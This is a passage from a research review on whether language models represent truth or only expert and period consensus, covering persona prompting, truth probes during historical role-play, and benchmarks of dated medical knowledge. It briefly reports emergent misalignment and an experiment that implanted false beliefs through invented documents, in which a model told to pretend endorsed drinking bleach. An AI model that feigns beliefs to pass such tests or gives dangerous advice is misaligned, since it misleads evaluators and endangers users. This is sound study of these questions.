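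In both cases the model judged the new source by the sources it was associated with. A model trained on the medical writing of 1840 could do the same. Treatises that were right about anatomy would make their claims about foul air more credible, and if nearly all of them blamed foul air for disease, the model would have little evidence against it. John Snow's later book on cholera would not stand out by its style, since he also wrote as a physician. Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as consistent with "facts that most domain experts agree upon". By that definition, a model with a perfect truthful persona would simulate expert consensus.

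### What later work has added

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) marked statements with one of two random tags. They used the first for statements that agreed with the rest of the training data and the second for statements that did not. When they later trained the model on new tagged statements, it learned more from those with the first tag. The effect was small, but it shows that ordinary training can lead a model to learn more from one source than another. The data had no truth labels, so the only sign of reliability was agreement with other text.

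*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) explains why distinguishing true from false statements helps a model predict text. In a collection of news articles, 2.09% of the event mentions with a definite label described something that had not happened. If these false mentions occurred independently, two mentions from the same article would both be false about 0.044% of the time, but they were both false 0.09% of the time. One false statement in an article is therefore a sign that others may follow.

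The researchers also built a simplified world in which each text makes two statements. Both are true with probability ρ, and otherwise both are random. When there are many possible statements, knowing which kind of text it is reading improves the model's prediction of the second statement by

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits. This benefit is 1 bit when half the texts are true and 0 when all of them are. A small network trained on such texts learned to separate true from false statements internally. But "true" in this world means whatever the training data most often state about a subject. If most texts blamed cholera on foul air, the same mechanism would presumably classify that claim as true.

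A model's answers depend on more than how often a statement appears in its training data. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on mathematics problems that appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution a probability of 50%. The largest model in the main experiment gave it 59.0% when the errors were random, but only 48.8% when they all followed one consistent false rule. The exception was a false rule of a different design, for which the figure was 55.6%. Past medical theories are more like consistent rules than random errors, so training may do little to filter them out.

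Finished models also defer to expertise, which is reasonable to a degree but can lead them into errors. In *Who Endorsed It?* (2026), researchers told models that a person with a certain level of expertise had endorsed an answer. The greater the expertise, the more often the models adopted a wrong answer. When told that a board-certified physician had endorsed a wrong answer on a medical exam, one small reasoning model also became more confident in that answer.

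### Does naming a present-day expert help?

If a model could play a more truthful character than its default one, naming that character might produce better answers. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a technical report from the Wharton business school, tested this with six models from OpenAI and Google. It compared twelve prompts: one without a persona, eight that named a world-class expert in a field such as physics or law, and three that named a layperson, a young child or a toddler who thinks the Moon is made of cheese.

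One of their tests was GPQA Diamond, which has 198 doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with doctorates in the relevant field get about 65% right, and skilled non-experts with full use of the web get 34%. Each model answered every question 25 times with each prompt. No expert persona reliably improved accuracy for any model, even when the expertise matched the question. The only significant gain, of about ten percentage points, came from telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was a young child. The researchers regard this as a quirk of that model. All three low-knowledge personas made o4-mini less accurate.

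On a second test, of engineering, law and chemistry questions, five expert personas modestly helped Gemini 2.0 Flash, but none significantly helped the other five models. When given the role of an expert in the wrong field, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer in more than 10 of the 25 attempts per question on average, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise.

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) found a clearer drop in accuracy. On a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a minimal description of an expert and 66.3% with a long one. The same kind of prompt improved writing, formatting and the refusal of harmful requests. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) similarly found that, over 1,140 open-ended questions, expert roles did best when the user wanted advice,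 while plain prompts often did better for explanations.

However, Joshi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a professor persona made models more truthful. These results may be compatible. For many misconceptions, the training text contains both a popular answer and an expert one, so naming a professor can help a model choose between them. A doctoral-level physics problem often has neither, and the model has to work out the solution. A persona prompt can only draw on what the model has already learned, so it offers no obvious way to go beyond what experts know.

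### Asking about belief and truth separately

A tester can also skip the persona and ask the model separately what experts believe about a claim and whether the claim is true. If the experts are physicians of 1840, the first answer should match the persona's answer and the second should match the default answer, without the distraction of period style. Asking about present-day experts adds a new test of whether the model's statements about the world ever differ from its own picture of present consensus.

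*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) asked models a similar pair of questions: whether they agreed with a statement, and whether most people would. The two answers differed in about 10% of cases.

In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), models rated their confidence in religious and scientific beliefs on a scale starting at 1. When they answered as human participants, their average initial ratings for religious beliefs were between 5.08 and 5.49, close to the ratings people gave. When asked for their own confidence, they gave ratings between 2.10 and 3.38. Their ratings for scientific beliefs hardly changed. So these models were not reporting the participants' views as their own. But a model simulating a more sceptical group, such as academic scientists, could have produced the same pattern.

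A difference between the model's answer about what present-day experts believe and its answer about what is true would be more informative. A model that always repeats present consensus would give the same answer to both questions unless it is mistaken about what experts think, which a tester could check against surveys. But a difference does not show that the model is right. Many writers explain what doctors believe and then argue, wrongly, that the doctors are mistaken, and a model could reproduce their view. The wording of a question can be enough to make a model repeat a false view. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a model answered correctly when asked whether COVID vaccines are safe, but accepted the false premise when asked why the vaccine is so deadly.

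To find out whether the disagreements are correct, a tester needs an answer key that does not come from the same experts. Suppose a model disagrees with experts on 20 of 200 yes-or-no claims, and later measurements support the model on 14 of them and the experts on 6. Disagreeing would then have made the model more accurate. If the numbers were reversed, it would have done better to repeat what the experts believed. Before the measurements were made, the tester would have seen 20 disagreements in either case.

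## What does the model represent as true while it plays the role?

Researchers can examine the numbers a model computes while it processes a claim, as well as its answers. A model playing a physician of 1840 might answer that foul air causes cholera while its internal activity still marks the claim as false. The role would then have changed the model's answer but not what the model represents as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black tested this with truth probes on characters from the past and found that ordinary role-play mostly works this way. How much this result shows depends on what a truth probe measures.

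### How a truth probe works

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, has 32 layers, and each activation contains 4,096 numbers.

To train a probe, researchers collect statements with known labels, such as "The city of Paris is in France" (true), and run each one through the model. They save the activation of the last token at one chosen layer, because by then the model has processed the whole statement. They then fit a simple classifier that predicts the label from the activation. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use this version:

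p(true) = σ(*w* · (*h* − *μ*)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here *h* is the activation, *μ* is the average activation over the training statements, and *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation. Fitting adjusts *w* until true statements tend to get values near 1 and false ones near 0. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and researchers call this direction a *truth direction*. They score a new statement by computing how far its activation lies along that direction.

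The usual measure of a probe's quality is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a value near 0 means the probe usually ranks false statements above true ones.

A probe with enough weights might fit a pattern that the model does not use. To check for this, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, replaced the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random ones. Four kinds of probe then had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 on the trained model. The probes had therefore found something that the model acquired in training, but that need not be truth. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on positive statements, and at layers 4 to 10 it ranked negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", almost exactly backwards.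 The problem disappeared in the middle layers. It also seems to depend on the model. Bao and colleagues' probes failed on negated statements in all six topics with Llama 2 7B, but succeeded in all six with the much more capable Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

### Putting a model into character

Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probe on 800 true and 800 false statements from a collection by Marks and Tegmark. They then applied it to the claims written for their 15 personas, 120 in each group, half on the persona's field and half on general knowledge of the era. The main comparison is between era-believed and era-false claims. Both are false by present consensus, so if the role affects them differently, the cause must be something other than that consensus, such as what the persona would have accepted.

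They put two models, Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller Qwen 3 8B, into each role in four ways:

- **System prompt:** a persona prompt like the Darwin one, placed before the conversation.
- **Biographical examples:** up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life, in the first person and without the name.
- **Persona fine-tuning:** further training on 300 answers in character.
- **Open Character Training:** a longer procedure that starts from a written account of the character's voice and worldview. The model learns to prefer another model's in-character answers to its own ordinary ones, and then trains on descriptions of itself as the character.

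Persona fine-tuning kept 98.4% of Llama's answers about its identity in character, compared with 100% for the system prompt and 50.4% for 32 biographical examples. Famous people were much easier to evoke than obscure ones. Failure to take on the role therefore can't explain a small change in the probe's reading after prompting or fine-tuning.

To compare models, the researchers rescaled the probe's scores so that 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. To test behaviour, they wrote a false claim into the conversation as if the model had made it, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A second model judged whether the first defended the claim. In another test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim, to see whether the model would reason from it.

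For comparison, they included models with *emergent misalignment*, a side effect in which training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly much more widely.

| Training | Shift towards "true", Llama | Defended, Llama | Reasoned from, Llama | Shift, Qwen | Defended, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% | +0.04 | 17.3% |
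| Open Character Training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% | +0.089 | 41.6% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% | +0.15 | 43% |

The first two rows concern era-believed claims. After persona fine-tuning, these scored 0.43 on Llama's scale, compared with 0.86 for era-true claims. The last row gives shifts for falsehoods about historical atrocities and the people behind them, so it is not directly comparable with the first two. But its larger shifts show that the method can detect a change of that size, which makes it less likely that the probe missed one in the role-playing models.

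The figures for the two kinds of character training are not quite comparable either. The +0.05 is how far era-believed claims moved, whereas the +0.124 is how much further they moved than matched era-false claims. The +0.124 also comes from layer 30, where a probe trained on plain text could not separate true statements from false ones in Llama's chat format. At layer 56, where the probe did work, this difference between era-believed and era-false claims was +0.201 for Open Character Training and close to zero for persona fine-tuning.

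Open Character Training also lowered the scores of truths that the persona's era rejected, such as continental drift for Darwin. The lighter methods did not lower them significantly. If a model had adopted Darwin's view of the world, its score for continental drift should have fallen as well as its score for the aether rising, so the lack of a significant drop is further evidence that a prompt changes little of what the model represents as true.

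### Acting can pass for belief

Sturgeon and colleagues give the example of a model fine-tuned to answer as Darwin, which asserted that the aether carries light. When challenged, it withdrew the claim but stayed in character, saying "I confess I am no physicist" and that it should not have spoken with such certainty.

Backing down on the aether does not show whether a model follows the evidence or reproduces present expert opinion. The challenge appeals to experts, and experts today reject the aether, so either kind of model could be expected to back down. Persona-fine-tuned Llama models defended era-true claims 64.9% of the time and era-false claims only 0.5% of the time, so they did not give way to every challenge, but both kinds of model would also show this difference.

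A high rate of defence is also ambiguous. Open Character Training rewards a model for staying in character, so a model that defends the aether 62.3% of the time may have become more persistent in playing its role. The probe's reading also shifted, which suggests that role-play is not the whole explanation, but it shifted modestly compared with the model's behaviour.

An experiment on implanted beliefs shows how easily a model can pass tests of belief by pretending. The experimenter trained Llama 3.3 70B on 10,000 invented documents stating that honey spoils quickly, then measured belief in four ways, including open questions and a direct choice between the false claim and the correct one. A copy of the model that had not been trained on the documents, and was only told to pretend that the claim was true, scored 100% on all four tests and outscored the trained model.

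The experimenter then tried a dangerous claim, that bleach is a good sports drink, hoping that a model would drop a pretence that could hurt someone. The pretending model endorsed drinking bleach about 20% of the time. But the model trained on documents about bleach endorsed it even less often, so the test did not separate belief from acting. The training may have been too weak to implant such an unlikely claim.

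### Why era-believed claims lose less

A system prompt lowered the probe's scores for every group of claims, but it lowered them least for era-believed claims. The table gives the changes in raw scores at layer 30 of Llama.

| Kind of claim | System prompt | Persona fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Simple facts true in every era | −2.38 | −2.55 |
| Era-true | −1.61 | −1.00 |
| Era-false | −1.88 | −1.67 |
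| Era-believed | −0.91 | −0.07 |

With a system prompt, era-believed claims fell by 0.97 less than era-false ones. At layer 56, the more reliable layer, this gap was 0.86 and was positive for all 15 personas. Sturgeon and colleagues interpret the gap as a slight shift towards the persona's worldview.

The top row of the table shows why the scores shouldn't be read as degrees of belief. If they were, the Darwin prompt would have made the model much less sure of simple facts that Darwin also accepted. The researchers found that the chat format itself shifts all scores, so they rely on differences between groups.

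Even the difference between groups may not reflect the particular persona. When the researchers gave Llama biographical facts about the right person, the gap was 0.88. With facts about other people from the study, it was still 0.67, about three-quarters as large, and with encyclopedia text it was 0.33 or 0.36. The Qwen results are better evidence for a persona-specific effect, since the gap was 1.18 with the right facts and slightly negative with facts about other people.

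Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested how truth probes respond to earlier sentences. If a model first reads that four children are playing in water, the claim that the children are wet should become more probable, and the probes did register this. But when the researchers replaced the relevant sentence with an unrelated one or with random characters, the score often moved by about as much. This effect of irrelevant text was roughly half as large for probes trained on claims that followed relevant sentences. A persona prompt also places a long piece of text before the claim, so we should expect the score to move somewhat even if the model's view of the claim has not changed.

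von Klinski and colleagues tested eight existing probes on answers that models gave in false-believing roles. On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the probes separated true answers from false ones well, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But all the true answers followed an assistant prompt and all the false ones followed a role prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. When the researchers placed both kinds of answer after the same role prompt, one probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33 and another from 0.86 to 0.44.

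They then investigated what the probes were detecting. In one test, the model was told to put its answer in square brackets, and the researchers compared a correct answer without brackets to a wrong answer with them. Nearly every probe scored the wrong answer higher, apparently because it followed the instruction. One of these probes, which closely resembles the one in the Darwin study, had an AUROC of only 0.07. A claim about the aether fits the instruction to be Darwin better than a claim that the Sun orbits the Earth, so a probe that responds to instruction-following could produce the gap even if the model's beliefs stayed the same. This explanation is uncertain because Sturgeon and colleagues placed their claims in the user's part of the conversation, where the model was not answering anyone. They report similar results with the claims in the model's part.

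Von Klinski and colleagues got better results by training a new probe on simple facts, including cases where the instructions demanded the wrong answer. After the shared role prompt, the probe had an AUROC of 0.976. This is good evidence that the assistant's usual view remains readable while the model plays a Ptolemaic astronomer or a medieval physician. However, the probe was scored against the model's default answers, on questions where those answers matched the accepted ones.

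### When a conversation changes the reading

A long conversation may change what the model represents as true more than a short role prompt does. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of each real answer. After a few examples, a probe for factual answers ranked false answers above true ones.

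The probe might have been detecting which answer the situation called for, so the researchers retrained it with opposite-day examples. They then replayed two conversations, one in which a model discusses its own consciousness and another in which it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. The probe's readings reversed for questions about the subject of the conversation but stayed roughly the same for general science questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum. The reversal occurred even though another model had written the replies. A science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect.

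The finding is hard to reconcile with the small shifts under a historical persona, but the studies differ in several ways. The Darwin prompt described a character, whereas in the replayed conversations the model appeared to have argued for the disputed claims itself, over several turns. Lampinen and colleagues think the model may be adapting to a role that the conversation suggests. If so, a model playing a physician might produce different readings after defending the foul-air theory of disease at length than it did just after receiving the prompt. A tester should then take readings throughout the conversation and include unrelated facts as a control.

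How well truth directions work also depends on the task. Poulis and colleagues found that they work best when the model only has to recall a fact, and become less reliable when it has to work out an answer in several steps. Asking the model to judge whether a statement is correct also changes the direction. Truth directions may therefore be less reliable when a model weighs John Snow's figures against the opinion of his profession, because that takes more than recall.

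### "Believed then" and "accepted now"

The best evidence that a model represents truth separately from the era's beliefs comes from a second probe, which Sturgeon and colleagues trained to distinguish era-believed claims from era-false ones. It was right 95.2% of the time. They compared its direction with the truth direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The result was −0.003, no further from 0 than they would expect for two random directions.

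If the model had stored past belief as a weaker form of truth, the two directions should have been similar. The truth probe also gave era-true claims an average score of +0.41, compared with −1.10 for era-believed claims and −0.97 for era-false ones, so past belief did not raise a claim's score. The model seems able to represent the aether as something Victorians accepted and, separately, as something people now reject.

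The second probe may have separated the claims partly by how they were written. The instructions for era-believed claims specified superseded theories and mistaken medical beliefs, and those for era-false claims included invented historical events, among other things. The researchers matched the topics, but a probe could still have learned to tell an old theory from a made-up event without representing what Darwin would have thought of either. A modern model wrote both sets, so they also reflect a modern picture of what people used to believe. A historian could check this by taking accepted and rejected claims on the same subject from the period's own books and testing whether the probe still separates them.

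The truth probe's more basic limitation is again the circular answer key. Truth and present consensus agree on its 1,600 training statements, so the direction it learned could equally represent "accepted by people today". The era-believed claims cannot separate the two, because they are both false and rejected today. A belief simulator that answers with present opinion by default could therefore produce all of these results by representing what Victorians accepted and what people accept now, without a separate representation of truth. Schouten and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty in separating a model's beliefs from commonly held ones.

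### Burns's argument for a few truth-like features

If human labels are the problem, one solution is to do without them. Burns and colleagues proposed a method called *contrast-consistent search*, which relies on the fact that a claim and its negation cannot both be true. The researchers give the model a question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and train a probe to assign probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ to the two versions. For each question, the probe tries to minimise

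L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second discourages the probe from giving 0.5 to both. The researchers don't have to label the right answers to train the probe, but they still need some way to decide afterwards which end of the direction means "true".

Burns argued in 2022 that searching a model's features could eventually separate what the model represents as true from what people believe. A feature for "what a human would say" helps a model predict human text. A feature for "what is true" may also help a sufficiently capable model, since some of the text it predicts comes from well-informed sources. But tracking what each particular person thinks would be of little use unless a prompt required it. Burns therefore expected a model to have only a few *truth-like features*, meaning features that obey the same consistency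 rules as truth. Researchers could find one, search for others that differ from it, and then work out what each one represents.

Burns suggested telling the feature for "what is true" apart from the feature for "what a human would say" by using questions that the model could answer but no person could. On those questions, "what a human would say" should be close to 50/50, while "what is true" should give a confident answer. If only two features were left, one yes-or-no piece of information would be enough to choose between them, and ten would be enough to choose among 1,024.

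Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, replied that consistency is far too weak a test. A probe can pass it by detecting any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter *k*. If the probe gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the property is present, and the reverse when it is absent, the probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0. The probe therefore gets a perfect score, L = 0, even though it has nothing to do with truth.

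The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They gave the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added a sentence giving a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the tone of the review. In a subtler version, the prompt described Alice's general views without stating her opinion on each example. Almost half of the probes, which differed only in their random starting values, still learned her opinion on the examples where it mattered. The researchers expect later methods to have the same trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates. If a model plays a physician of 1840, a probe could likewise learn the physician's opinions instead of what the model knows.

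Other critics doubted that a model would have only a few truth-like features. A model that can write in the voice of any political faction or profession might represent a consistent set of opinions for each. Consistency alone would allow many more sets. If a model stored 100 unrelated facts along separate directions, reversing any selection of them would still leave a consistent set of opinions, which gives 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities. Real models probably do not store facts so neatly. Even if they did, 100 well-chosen bits of information could in principle identify the right set, so having many features would make Burns's plan harder but not impossible.

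Another reply was that human labels matter less than how simply the model represents truth. If it represents truth along one simple direction, an ordinary probe trained on human labels has a good chance of finding that direction too. If the simplest feature is instead "the answer people would give", both methods may find that feature.

Burns's proposal also rules out test questions about overturned beliefs, because people today are confident of the answers and both features would agree. Even on questions that no person can answer, a confident reading could come from a simulated better-informed person or from a mistake, so a tester would still need a later measurement to check it.

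Burns said that the original experiments had not separated a model's beliefs from what a human would say. He guessed that language models at the time represented only the latter. If he was right, a probe on one of those models could find only human opinion, no matter how the probe was trained.

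## What do benchmarks of dated knowledge measure?

A model can play a physician of 1840 accurately only if it knows what physicians believed in 1840, as opposed to 1800 or 1880. Many benchmarks test whether models attach the right answer to the right date. A high score does not necessarily show that a model follows how knowledge improves, because many of the questions concern things that changed in the world or in official advice, where the older answer was never a mistake.

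### Three kinds of change

The answer to a dated question can change because the fact changed, as when a country elects a new president, or because a recommendation changed, as when a medical society revises its guidelines. It can also change because people changed their belief about a fact that stayed the same, as when physicians stopped blaming foul air for cholera.

*Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues, 2025) tests models on facts that have changed over time. In one item, the question is who was president of the USA, and the model is given the answer "Barack Obama" twice, once with the year 2011 and once with 1998. The model passes if it gives the name a higher probability with 2011.

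*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests models on medical recommendations that have changed. One item describes a Korean woman with a body mass index (BMI) of 24.2, a large waist, signs of diabetes and a fatty liver. She is not obese under a Korean society's 2022 guideline, because her BMI is below 25, but she is obese under its 2024 guideline, which also considers waist measurement. The researchers change only the year in the question, which changes the correct option.

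*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) tests models on beliefs that have changed, using Cochrane reviews, which pool the evidence on a medical question. One item asks whether long-term antibiotics help prevent repeated urinary infections in children. The 2011 review called for larger studies, and the 2019 review concluded that the drugs may help a little. The paper labels the first verdict "not enough information" and the second "supported", and compares the model's answer with each.

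Only a changed belief can help to separate truth from consensus. The president has changed since 1998, but that doesn't mean people were wrong then about who was president. No measurement could show whether the Korean woman is really obese, because medical societies decide where to draw the line. But whether antibiotics prevent these infections is a question of fact, and their effect was presumably much the same in 2011 and 2019.

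A single benchmark can mix these kinds of change. Guan and colleagues also include a Spanish guideline on rectal cancer that disappears after initial treatment. In 2021 the guideline reserved monitoring without surgery for trials and selected patients, but in 2025 it said doctors should offer this option because results were comparable to those of surgery. Unlike the new definition of obesity, this revision rests on evidence about a fact that did not change, yet both revisions count equally towards a model's score.

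Even among the Cochrane questions, few beliefs were overturned. Vladika and colleagues found 512 questions whose verdict had changed. In 237 of them, the earlier verdict was "not enough information", so the later review filled a gap. In another 160, the later review withdrew the earlier verdict because the evidence was inconclusive. The remaining 115 went from "supported" to "refuted" or the other way round.

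Vladika and colleagues tested eight models, which gave the outdated verdict on 32% to 41% of the 512 questions. They take this as a sign of outdated knowledge, but choosing at random among three labels would produce about 33%. Six of the eight models agreed more with the old verdicts than with the new ones, mostly by only a few points. Older reviews also appear more often than newer ones in the public training data of one model, OLMo 2. A preference for old verdicts could therefore come from repetition, but the differences are too small to establish much.

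### How reliably models date facts

Ammar Khodja and colleagues tested 18 models on 2,003 well-known facts, such as marriages, team memberships and terms of office. For each fact, they compared the probability each model gave the answer under correct and incorrect dates. The five best models favoured the correct date in 72% to 83% of comparisons. But the model that most often got every comparison for a fact right, Gemma 2 27B, did so for only 6% of facts.

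Each fact is tested with hundreds of comparisons, and one error is enough to fail the stricter test. The size of the errors is more informative. On facts that a model got right at least 95% of the time, 28% of the wrong dates it still preferred were far from the true period. For an eight-year presidency such as Obama's, "far" means at least eight years from the midpoint, an error that a person who knew when he was president would not make.

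Models can also give the right answer without using the date. Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025), in *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, asked a small model who was prime minister of Pakistan in 1992. It correctly named Nawaz Sharif, but gave the same name for 1970, 1995 and 2010. When the researchers removed the year from questions that six models had answered correctly, the models still got 51% to 61% of them right. This can happen when the rest of the question identifies the answer or when the most familiar name happens to be correct.

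Underwood and colleagues ran a similar check on their *Chronologic* benchmark by giving GPT-5.4 the questions with the wrong descriptions of period and setting. Its score on knowledge and inference fell only from 93.1 to 85.9. Some of these questions concern arithmetic or grammar, where the period often matters little. A tester who wants to measure dated knowledge should therefore repeat each question with the date changed or removed and see whether the answer changes when it should.

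### Temporal heads

Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, searched three small models for the parts that connect a year with an answer. They studied attention heads, components that move information between the words of a text. They compared the components needed for dated facts, such as a footballer's team in 1999, with those needed for undated ones, such as the colour of the inside of a fruit. A few heads, which they called *temporal heads*, mattered only for the dated facts. The researchers then switched these heads off by setting their output to zero.

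| Model | Heads switched off | Dated facts | Undated facts | General trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 29.7 → 25.6 | 61.8 → 61.7 | 55.4 → 54.9 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 1 | 22.4 → 19.8 | 62.7 → 62.6 | 49.7 → 49.5 |
| Phi-3 mini | 1 | 35.4 → 26.0 | 59.8 → 60.6 | 46.8 → 46.2 |

The figures for dated and undated facts are average probabilities of the right answer, in per cent, and those for trivia are F1 scores out of 100. With its temporal heads turned off, Llama 2 more often named a South Korean president from the wrong year. The researchers also corrected a mistake by adding a head's activity from another prompt, which changed the answer from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev. The heads also had an effect, though a weaker one, when the prompt said "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens", so they respond to more than digits.

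Most of the dated knowledge remained, so other parts of the model must contribute. Park and colleagues tested knowledge of presidents, company leaders and sports teams, not scientific beliefs. If the same attention heads help a model recall what physicians believed in 1840, that would partly explain how a date in a persona prompt selects the period's opinions. It would not show what the model takes to be true, because recalling an old opinion, like recalling a past president, only requires a link between a date and an answer.

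### Old and new medical guidelines

TempoMed-Bench, by Guan and colleagues, is a detailed test of models' knowledge of when medical advice changed. The researchers began with 23,195 articles from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, that had "guideline" in the title or article type. They used a language model to pick out guidelines from professional societies and look for earlier versions by the same society on the same topic. After further searches and corrections, they had 3,411 series of guidelines.

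Where the full texts were available, a model extracted recommendations that had changed. Another model checked that the old and new versions concerned the same patients and the same decision but gave different advice. This left 721 pairs. For each pair, a model wrote an exam-style question whose options were the new recommendation, the old one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know".

When the question named the newer guideline, GPT-5 chose the new recommendation 71% of the time and the old one 15% of the time. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 55% and 25%. Accuracy was lower for more recent guidelines, but it declined gradually instead of dropping at the model's training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer advice appears less often in the training text.

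When the question named the older guideline, the models were only 25% to 54% as accurate as when it named the newer one, depending on the model. In a comparison of models with and without search tools, GPT-5 scored 79.7% on new guidelines and 37.7% on old ones. One set of tools raised its score on old guidelines to 51.9%, so it still missed nearly half the old recommendations.

The researchers also questioned five models about series with exactly two versions. For each year from 2000 to 2026, they asked whether the model agreed with the old recommendation, and whether it agreed with the new one, "according to the most recent guideline" at that date. Ideally, a model would accept only the old recommendation before the update and only the new one afterwards.

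| Pattern of answers | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | MedGemma 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes at the right year | 3.6% | 1.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Changes at the wrong year | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Accepts only the new statement throughout | 12.7% | 21.8% | 21.8% | 14.5% | 9.1% |
| Accepts only the old statement throughout | 0% | 5.5% | 7.3% | 12.7% | 1.8% |
| Accepts both throughout | 0% | 5.5% | 14.5% | 9.1% | 52.7% |
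| Rejects both throughout | 0% | 0% | 7.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% |
| No consistent pattern | 78.2% | 63.6% | 49.1% | 58.2% | 34.5% |

MedGemma, a small medical model from Google, accepted both statements in more than half the cases, which looks more like a tendency to agree than knowledge of either guideline. GPT-5 found the right year in only 3.6% of cases, but the sample is small. The percentages fit a total of 55 pairs, so 3.6% would be two pairs.

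The ideal pattern is also questionable because it requires a model to accept the old statement in every year before the update, including years before the old guideline existed. If a society first issued its advice in 2015, a model that rejected the statement for 2005 could be historically correct but fail to match the ideal pattern.

### Retracted papers

A journal can withdraw, or *retract*, a paper after finding serious problems with it. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed papers that journals had retracted before October 2023. The models could not search the web. GPT OSS 120B recognised 18% of the papers as retracted, Gemma 3 27B recognised 16%, and DeepSeek R1 recognised 12%.

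All three models identified the same 14 retracted papers, where about one at most would be expected by chance, and they very rarely called a sound paper retracted, so they were not guessing. But they often gave the wrong reasons for a retraction. For a paper on superconductivity near room temperature, Gemma mentioned fabricated data, while the journal's notice described problems with the origin of the materials, the measurements and the data processing. When the models answered "not retracted", they often said only that the abstract didn't mention a retraction, so they may have had information that they didn't use.

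Thelwall also asked the models whether published papers contained clear errors in their methods. Gemma answered yes for at least 97% of the papers in each of eight journals. This suggests that it cannot identify bad papers by examining them, so its correct answers about retractions probably come from reports in its training data. Retraction is also an unreliable sign that a paper is wrong, because journals can retract a correct paper for plagiarism and many false claims are never retracted.

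*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tested whether models still reproduce the claims of retracted papers. OLMo 3 7B, a small model, gave the exact answer to 88% of one set of questions about such claims and 85% of another. The researchers kept only claims on which this model had already answered at least two types of question correctly, so these figures do not estimate how common the problem is. A correct answer shows only that the model can reproduce a claim, not that it would defend the claim if told of the retraction.

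The researchers then trained the model to forget the claims, using only the first set of questions. With one method, the model's score on that set fell from 88% to 45%, but its score on the second set, which asked about the same claims in different words, fell only from 85% to 78%. The training had mostly suppressed particular questions and answers. Another method lowered both scores sharply in Llama 3 8B, but it also reduced that model's score on a general knowledge test from 65% to 51%.

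### Anticipating later claims

Researchers can also test whether models predict findings that nobody has published yet, rather than whether they reflect a correction. *SCIENCEMETER* (2025) groups papers from ten fields into 5,148 sets of three on related subjects: one from before the model's training cutoff, one from after it, and a still later one that stands for the future. For each paper, GPT-4o wrote one claim that the paper supports and one that it does not.

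The researchers updated two models with the middle papers, either by further training or by putting the paper in the prompt. They then asked the models whether claims from the later papers were supported or refuted. In another task, the models had to write a claim that the later paper would support. An answer counted only if it was correct and the model seemed confident. The researchers used only claims on which the model had not been confident before the update. In computer science, the best method preserved 85.9% of the older knowledge and taught the models 71.7% of the new claims, but the models correctly anticipated only 37.7% of the later ones.

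This comes closer to testing judgement, because a model cannot repeat a paper it has never seen. But the answer key comes from the later paper, which may be wrong. A belief simulator could also do well by predicting what researchers in a field are likely to claim next. The test therefore does not meet all the earlier conditions for telling a simulator from a truth-tracker.

### Why neither a perfect nor a poor score settles the question

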